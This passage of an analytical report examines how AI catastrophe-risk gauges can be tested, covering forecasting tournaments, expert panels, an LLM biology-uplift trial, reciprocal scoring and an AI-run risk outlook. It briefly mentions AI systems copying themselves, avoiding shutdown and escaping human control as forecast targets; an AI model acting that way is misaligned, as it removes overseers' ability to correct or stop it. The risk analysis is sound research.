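The tail exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1, events ten times as large are a tenth as frequent. Suppose AI causes one event a year that costs at least $1 billion. The expected number of larger events per year, written as a percentage, would be:

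| Damage of at least | α = 0.7 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $10 billion | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| $100 billion | 4% | 1% | 0.25% |
| $220 billion | 2.3% | 0.45% | 0.09% |

All three columns agree on the most frequent events but differ by a factor of 25 on the largest. Waiting for more data reduces the uncertainty only slowly, because the standard error of α is about α/√n, where n is the number of events. After 20 years, with 20 events and an estimate of 1.0, the 95% interval for α would run from about 0.56 to 1.44. The yearly frequency of a $220 billion event could then be anything from 4.8% to 0.04%.

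Even this range depends on the same power law holding for events of every size. It may not, because large AI disasters could have different causes from small ones. Twenty years of fraud and software failures would reveal little about AI systems that escape human control. The formula could also overestimate how often the largest events occur, if something limits the damage an event can do.

A series of increasingly severe events is more useful for testing a gauge's forecasts of the smaller events than for calculating its forecast of the worst one. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a 62% chance of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. If the hazard is constant from the end of 2026, that is about 4% a year, or a one in three chance within ten years. A gauge that published similar figures for several smaller events would begin to build a record in the 2030s.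 But a good record on those events would not confirm the panel's 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity, because that figure also depends on how often smaller disasters turn into enormous ones.

### AI and the risk of an epidemic

The best example so far of testing a chain of causes link by link comes from biology. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts.

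The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI met certain conditions, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in laboratory experiments.

Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

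The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now that AI has passed the test. The 0.3% estimate should be an average of the risks with and without a pass, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Even if the risk without a pass were zero, the probability of a pass could have been at most 20%, because 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%. This limit is approximate, since medians from a group need not fit together exactly. The experts were therefore estimating the risk in a situation they thought unlikely, and they may have imagined that AI would be much more useful in practice by the time it passed. The early pass shows that their timing was wrong, but not whether passing the test makes an epidemic five times as likely.

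*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) later tested part of that claim with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 76 of them worked with the internet alone, while the other 77 could also use the leading AI models, including o3, without the usual safety filters. Both groups had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless type of virus, with no instruction from staff.

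Only 5.2% of the AI group completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. Novices with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

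The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of completing all three tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how low the completion rates were. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which real attackers would have to obtain themselves. Today's models are also much more capable than those of mid-2025.

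The comparison is still informative because the models the novices used included the one that had matched the virologists on the written test. Any help it gave them in the laboratory was far less dramatic than its test result.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the three tasks. The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered that estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

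Parry and colleagues then asked what a repeat of the trial with newer models would change. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group, the median forecast of an outbreak would rise to 0.7%. The evidence for the whole chain is therefore very uneven:

| Link | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI can solve expert virology problems on paper | Test of o3 | Matched the best team of virologists |
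| AI helps novices do the laboratory work | Trial by Hong and colleagues | No significant difference in completing the three tasks |
| More skilled novices make an outbreak more likely | Forecasts only | 0.7% a year if AI makes novices five times as successful |

The last link may stay untested for a long time, partly because governments and companies can break the chain. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. If 2028 passes without incident, AI could therefore still be dangerously good at biology.

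### Questions that separate rival views

People who disagree about a distant catastrophe can look for nearer events they also disagree about. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they differ. Eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, spent eight weeks on it. By the end, the two groups had barely moved towards each other. The median concerned participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

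The main task was to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress went by without such a finding. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would change their views.

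An example with invented numbers shows why one answer settles so little. Suppose the concerned group puts the risk at 20%, thinks "yes" and "no" equally likely, and would move to 24% after a "yes" and 16% after a "no". These two figures should average 20%, because if the group expected its estimate to fall on average, it should have lowered it already. The sceptics might rise to 0.6% after a "yes". A "no" would then narrow the gap between the groups from about 20 percentage points to 16, but a "yes" would widen it to more than 23, even though both groups had become more worried.

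The institute estimated that one of its best real questions would close about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 points between a typical pair of opponents. Questions on popular topics, such as AI's near-term economic effects and its progress on many capabilities, would close less of it. This weakens the case for gauges that rely on capability scores, since a rising score would do little to resolve the disagreement about catastrophe.

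Advance questions can also show which side forecasts better, even if nobody changes their mind. If one group gives an event a 60% chance, the other gives it 20%, and the event happens, the result favours the first group by three to one. Four independent results like that would favour it by 81 to one. Most of the institute's questions will have answers in 2030, when such a comparison could be made.

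Such a test would be a less clear guide to 2100, because much of the disagreement concerns later events. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar chances of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years (40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics). The sceptics could therefore be right about everything before 2030 and wrong about the following decades, or the other way round.

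Near-term questions are still worth asking if a gauge's publisher says beforehand how much each answer would move the reading, as the forecasters did for a repeat of the biology trial. IMD has named thresholds for its clock's next move. If it gave each one a measure, a deadline and a number of minutes, outsiders could check whether the clock moved as promised.

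## What human forecasters' track records can show

The two sides in the adversarial collaboration ended with estimates of 20% and 0.12%. One way to choose between them is to score both sides on questions that already have answers. The argument is that a group that has been more accurate about the past few years also deserves more trust about the rest of the century. A gauge's publisher relies on this argument when it cites superforecasters, because their records consist of short-range questions.

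### From near questions to distant ones

The argument works only if near-term scores reflect skill rather than luck, which takes many questions that don't all depend on the same few events. The skill also has to carry over to distant questions, and forecasters have to take those just as seriously even though they may never see a score. Finally, accurate and inaccurate forecasters have to hold different views of the distant risk, because otherwise knowing who is accurate doesn't help in choosing a number.

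There is good evidence that people can forecast the near future with skill. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) describes four years of forecasting tournaments, sponsored by US intelligence agencies, with more than 400 questions. The superforecasting team's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, which included a market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. To catch half of the events that happened, superforecasters would raise false alarms in roughly 16% of the cases where the event didn't happen, compared with roughly 31% for regular forecasters.

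The organisers had chosen events they thought 10% to 90% likely, such as the collapse of the Assad regime in 2013. Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme events, and his colleagues objected that such tournaments are no guide to rare disasters. Tetlock and colleagues reply that they never claimed otherwise. They expect superforecasters' advantage to shrink towards zero as events get rarer. They say that nobody has tested how well superforecasters can adapt to such risks. They also point out that governments need some estimate of which disasters are likely because they can't prepare for every one. That need is a good reason to ask for estimates, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are accurate.

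Forecasters also have little chance to learn from distant questions. They can't find out within months whether they misjudged the risk of extinction by 2100, as they can with an election. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) name this slow feedback and the shortage of good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes as obstacles.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

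The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to test whether near and distant forecasts are linked. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some questions had deadlines a year or two away, and others ran to 2100. Participants could win prizes for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

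Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the experts gave 3%, according to the essay *The Extinction Tournament*. The tournament's organisers counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

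By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A sample of the educated public scored far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The questions could therefore detect a large difference in skill, but they showed none between superforecasters and experts, whose estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of eight.

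The two groups did make different mistakes. Four of the resolved questions concerned AI's performance on MATH (competition problems), MMLU, QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. These are the probabilities each group had given to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
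| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably explains all four results, so together they are closer to a single result, which would favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the four were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 (the product of the four ratios between the columns).

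On climate technology, the experts made larger errors than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate only on AI. The scores may therefore depend more on which technologies happened to speed up than on who forecasts better.

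Neither kind of forecaster, taken individually, beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Like a forecaster who always says 0%, the rules would be useless for predicting the first catastrophe of its kind.

Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. Medians did not beat trend extrapolation, and the evidence that they beat a forecast of no change was weak. Medians help because people's errors partly cancel. If the true value is 50 and five people say 30, 40, 55, 60 and 70, their individual errors range from 5 to 20, but the median is off by only 5. If all five had said 25 less, the median would be off by 20. A panel's median is therefore a better basis for a gauge than one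 famous person's P(doom), but it can't remove a mistake that nearly everyone makes, such as underestimating how fast AI will progress.

### Accuracy and views on long-run risk

The institute also divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So far, then, the forecasters' track records don't help anyone choose between 0.38% and 3%.

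A real link could have gone unnoticed. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and luck in the accuracy scores makes any true correlation look weaker:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √k

Suppose more skilled forecasters really do give lower estimates of the risk, with a correlation of −0.30 between skill and estimate. If k, the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill, is only 0.25, the expected correlation between scores and estimates is −0.30 × √0.25 = −0.15, and a study of this size would miss it about half the time. With 38 questions, several of them about the same trends, luck may well account for the other three quarters of the variation.

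A more serious limit is that the AI questions concerned benchmarks and other signs of progress, so they tested whether people understood how capable AI would become, not how much harm it would do. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups gave similar answers on topics with plenty of past data, such as global warming and how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, but disagreed about things that had never happened, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe. Most near-term questions are about topics with plenty of past data, so a good score on them is weak evidence of skill at forecasting unprecedented events.

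It is also unclear how much the experts knew about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. He also thought the organisers spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions.

More questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one (0.99/0.91). Even a "yes" would mainly be evidence about the speed of AI progress.

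### How forecasts of AI's speed have held up

More recent forecasts had the same fault. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and later joined a forecasting panel. Even Todd's own forecasts, which were bolder than most, were often too cautious:

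| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
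| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only AI company leaders tended to overestimate it, and their error was slight. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that many people considered extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts. Events moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

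Some of the errors came from how people extended trends. Todd explains that on these tests a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. A forecaster who adds two points a year predicts 10% three years later, while one who expects the score to keep doubling predicts 32%. The two forecasts are close at first, so a forecaster can wrongly add points for a year or two before anyone notices.

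Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's new panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance of a solution that year (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). OpenAI published its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September. Alexander notes that forecasters have underestimated AI's speed every year, which is stronger evidence against them than one surprise.

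Todd chose which forecasts to score, and several depend on the same advance in reasoning models, so the list may exaggerate the problem. Epoch AI's survey *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is less selective and found smaller errors. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills. They predicted 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and AI reached 72.6%. Their forecast for the hacking test Cybench was 20 points too low. The larger errors were again underestimates, but over a single year they were fairly small.

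Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, which also bears on danger. Todd agrees that it hasn't had one. People who underestimated what AI could do therefore didn't necessarily underestimate its effects on the world.

### Errors about speed and errors about danger

Forecasters can underestimate AI risk by expecting powerful AI too late or by expecting it to be too harmless. The tournament's organisers later asked a question that helps to separate these mistakes. When they told superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%. So even if the superforecasters were badly wrong about AI's speed, correcting that mistake might raise their estimate by a factor of only 2.6. It would still be a third of the experts' 3%, which would presumably also rise under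 the same assumption. Most of the remaining disagreement was about what AGI would do once it existed.

The same distinction matters for the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which has been asking AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI since 2025. *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project. Its ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked for the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts answered once without any conditions, and again for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median answers were:

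| Deadline | Slow progress | No condition | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

These answers can be used to estimate how much an error about speed would matter. A weight of 25% on the rapid scenario and 75% on the slow one gives the unconditional 2% by 2050 (0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1%). Raising the weight on rapid progress to 50% would increase the figure to 3%, and certainty of rapid progress would increase it to 5%. This is rough, because progress could also fall between the two scenarios and medians needn't combine exactly. Still, if the experts are right about how dangerous each scenario is, correcting their view of AI's speed can't take the 2050 figure much above 5%. To reach 25%, someone would have to think the experts had also misjudged the danger.

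The two mistakes could share a cause, because a forecaster who habitually distrusts predictions of dramatic change will tend to give low figures for both progress and catastrophe. A large error on progress is therefore some reason to raise the catastrophe estimate too. But the experts expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture, so forecasters don't always underestimate change. The record on AI's speed justifies moderately higher estimates of danger, mostly because it points to powerful AI arriving sooner, but it can't show whether the risk of catastrophe once such AI exists is 1%, 5% or 20%.

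The medians also hide a wide spread. Murphy and colleagues found that, across the panel's questions, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A publisher who quotes only "2% by 2050" leaves out both. The median is still useful for following opinion over time, because a rise from 2% to 4% shows that the panel has become more worried, even if neither figure is accurate. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, compares such work to the surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have run since the 1960s.

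### Smaller harms that will resolve sooner

The panel's questions about smaller harms will test it better. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median probability given for an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were much less worried about extinction than experts were. Their higher figure here suggests that they expect AI to do serious damage but are sceptical about damage on the largest scale.

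Both groups gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will happen by 2031. Multiplying these chances by the medians gives the experts about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, and the superforecasters about 18% and 35%. These figures are too close for the event to show which group is better. The outcome would better distinguish the experts from the public. An event by 2050 would favour the experts by 1.8 to one (62/35), and no event by then would favour the public by 1.7 to one (65/38).

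The survey also included cybercrime, where annual figures already exist. Losses reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert predicted the following losses:

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

These forecasts concern harm instead of test scores, and the first result should come in 2027. They will be awkward to score because the scenarios describe AI in 2030, and nobody will know for certain in 2027 which scenario's forecast to compare with the result. Reported losses also depend on how many victims complain to the FBI. The institute could make later surveys easier to score by also asking for an unconditional forecast of each year's losses.

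Another forecasting question was when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters gave this a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because the models had already been released. That was correct under the published wording, but a reader who remembered the question only as "governments restrict AI" would think the event had happened.

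### Reciprocal scoring

Some questions will not be answered within anyone's working life, and others, such as what would have happened under a different policy, never will be. Forecasters cannot be scored against the outcome of these questions, so reciprocal scoring rewards each forecaster for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method in which the organiser divides people with strong forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person's prize depends on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth. *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the truth a "Schelling point", an answer that people can settle on without communicating.

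Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can settle on an answer other than the truth. Suppose three people have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer remains stable if at least one person always works hard, the others know this, and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same figure.

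They also write down what a forecaster is trying to maximise:

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − cost of effort

Here f is the forecast, θ is the truth and m is the average forecast of the others. The forecaster's own concern for the truth is α, and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. The best forecast is a weighted average of what the forecaster believes and what the forecaster expects the others to say:

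f = (α × own estimate + π × expected average) / (α + π)

In the model, everyone's information is centred on the truth, so the two parts coincide and honesty is the best strategy. This can fail when a forecaster thinks the others are wrong. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 2%, and has an α of 1 and a π of 3 should announce (10% + 6%)/4, or 4%. On a subject like AI, where skilled people disagree widely, the prize can therefore hide the disagreement that readers most need to know about.

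Karger and colleagues suggest using people with proven records, so that forecasters have less reason to expect bias. They also suggest large teams, because both teams are then likely to find the same information. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Neither measure helps if the forecasters share a mistaken assumption.

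In a June 2021 test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 ordinary participants forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures, share prices and COVID-19 cases, for the end of that month. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy (ordinary scoring), another competed for prizes based on predicting a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, where lower is better, reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring (−0.52 and −0.53), and both beat the control group (−0.34). On a second measure, which also covered the forecasters' ranges, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring. The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can get people to make an effort, but only on questions that had plenty of past data and would be answered in less than four weeks.

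A second study shows that forecasters can agree closely on one question and still be far off on a related one. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. Yet their combined median forecast for American COVID-19 deaths in 2021 was 110,212, and the true number had reached almost 317,000 by late September. They also predicted 280,000 deaths for 2020, when there were nearly 379,000. Their ranking of the policies may still have been good, and some later studies support parts of it.

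LEAP has used a related method whose results are easy to misread. It asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched each of several scenarios, and the average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a probability. But an expert could answer 23% either because they saw a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel would recognise it, or because they were certain of a borderline case that 23% of the panel would call rapid. The institute changed its wording after critics pointed this out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

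*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives three reasons for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe in the 2022 tournament to the experts' higher ones. Participants with lower estimates were better at predicting other people's answers, those with high estimates showed signs of general pessimism, and the admittedly scant evidence on track records seemed to favour superforecasters. The tournament's accuracy results, published later, weaken the last reason because superforecasters and experts did equally well.

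The first reason is also weak, because people can predict a group's median estimate accurately without understanding the risk. Suppose 80 of 100 participants put a risk at 1%, the other 20 put it at 20%, and all of them assume that others think as they do. The 80 will predict the group's median perfectly and the 20 will be far off, even if the true risk is 20%. To find out whether the people with lower estimates also understand the danger better, researchers would have to score their forecasts of harms that have happened, such as the cybercrime losses in the panel's survey.

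## A gauge run by AI forecasters

Surveys of human experts are slow, and people get tired of answering hundreds of questions. The ninth survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel stayed open for three weeks. The institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook instead gets new forecasts from AI models every week. Its readings are probabilities of specific events by specific dates, so outsiders can audit them much more thoroughly than they can audit a clock or an index.

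### How the Outlook produces a reading

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale of general capability, with only one model from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. The reading is the unweighted median of the four models' probabilities, which is the average of the middle two.

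The main event the models forecast is a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, with AI as the proximate cause. The models also forecast catastrophes from any cause, the disempowerment of humanity, and smaller harms such as cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics. The thresholds for the smaller harms can count either deaths or financial damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. That is $2.2 million per death, which is more sensible than the $100,000 per death in the definition that Saeri and colleagues used.

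On 10 September 2026, the forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the middle two forecasts must average 6%, and neither can be much below 4.5%. Three models were therefore fairly close together, while Opus 5 was nearer to the human experts' 2%. The mean of all four would have been 5.25%, so the choice of the median made little difference.

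### How the risk is spread over time

Each reading covers the whole period up to its deadline. The hazard-rate formula shows how much risk this implies per year between one deadline and the next:

| Deadline | AI-caused catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause | Yearly risk from AI | Yearly risk from other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 0.14% | 0.18% |
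| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 0.29% | 0.10% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 0.14% | 0.11% |

The figures pass the simplest test of consistency. Every AI-caused catastrophe is also a catastrophe, so the probability of an AI-caused one can't be higher than that of any catastrophe, and the median forecasts meet this condition at all four deadlines. A failure would have proved that at least one model had contradicted itself, but a model could still have contradicted itself without changing the order of the medians.

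More strangely, the yearly risk from AI rises 14-fold after the first 12 months, doubles after 2030 and halves after 2050. This could reflect a considered view that today's AI can't kill a tenth of humanity, that the systems of the 2030s and 2040s might, and that a world that survives until 2050 will have learned to control them. The human experts' median forecasts follow a similar but much flatter path, at about 0.07% a year until 2030, 0.09% until 2050 and 0.06% after that.

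That explanation doesn't account for the last column, which shows the yearly risk from other causes, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics. This risk becomes six times as high after the first 12 months, then falls by almost half. It is hard to see why 2028 should be so much more dangerous than the coming year. Some of the rise could come from disasters in which AI plays a part but isn't the proximate cause, and subtracting figures derived from medians is inexact. But the models may give a very low probability whenever the deadline is close.

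The early readings for AI also don't fit well with the later ones. If the risk grew by a constant factor, it would have to nearly triple each year to match both 0.01% and 0.47%, and it would reach about 0.5% a year by the end of 2030. But the average for the next 20 years is only 0.29%, so the risk would have to peak around 2030 and then drop, which few readers would guess from the headline figures.

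The institute could easily check whether the models' forecasts are consistent. In a separate session, it could ask for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe between 2051 and 2100, given that none has happened before 2051. The answer that fits the published readings is 6.7% (6.3/94). It could also add deadlines such as 2035 and 2075 and see whether the answers lie on the same curve. Few human panels would agree to answer so many versions of one question.

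Later readings will provide another test. In September 2027, the new 12-month reading should be between 0.03%, if the risk nearly triples each year, and 0.14%, if it jumps to the average for the years to 2030. Reassuring news could justify a lower figure once, but if the reading is 0.01% every September, the models are always placing the danger just beyond the coming year.

### The factor of 1.42 for faster progress

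The Outlook also tracks how the forecasts depend on the speed of AI progress. The models forecast the highest ECI score of any AI model on 10 March 2027, with a median of 176. Each model then assumed that the score would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast. Under that assumption, the forecast probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 across the ensemble, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

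Scores above and below the median are equally likely, so the risks under fast and slow progress must average 0.47%. If the risk in the upper half is typically 1.42 times that average, the risk in the lower half must be about 0.58 times the average, or 0.27%. Six months of fast progress instead of slow progress would then multiply the risk by about 2.4. If the Outlook's forecast for slow progress is far from 0.27%, its conditional and unconditional forecasts are inconsistent.

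In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the human experts' figure for 2030 was about 12 times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. But the scenarios described AI in 2030, and progress can vary much more over several years than over six months.

Nobody can test the factor directly, because only one rate of progress will occur before 2030. But the factor implies how the Outlook should move. If the top score in March 2027 is at the 75th percentile and there is no other important news, the 2030 reading should be close to 0.67%. If the reading is still 0.47%, the conditional forecast was a poor guide to how the models revise their estimates.

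The score itself will also be a useful early test. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has an ECI of 150 by definition, and Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The record rose by 16 points in about a year, and the forecast of 176 adds ten more in six months, which implies no slowdown.

For this test to be fair, the institute has to decide which version of the ECI counts. Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the same model 166 in October. Epoch AI has also changed the statistics behind the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Two points is a fifth of the rise that the Outlook's models expected, so a change of method could make ordinary progress look fast.

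AI models may also be less skilled at conditional questions. According to Alexander, the institute tested the models about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters. They are working on a new test, with results due in a few months.

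Even a perfect conditional forecast wouldn't show what slowing AI down would achieve. In Alexander's example, if an opposition party tends to win elections when the economy is already bad, its victory will predict a bad economy without causing one. Similarly, a surge of investment could both raise the top ECI score and lead to hasty releases. The factor of 1.42 would then include the effect of the haste, which a limit on capability might not remove. The preliminary forecasts for different AI policies that the institute published with the Outlook have the same problem.

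The institute is studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, so they can see what would have happened and how well an AI model predicted it. They can't replay real events this way, but skill at predicting a game may not carry over to AI policy.

### What parity on ForecastBench covers

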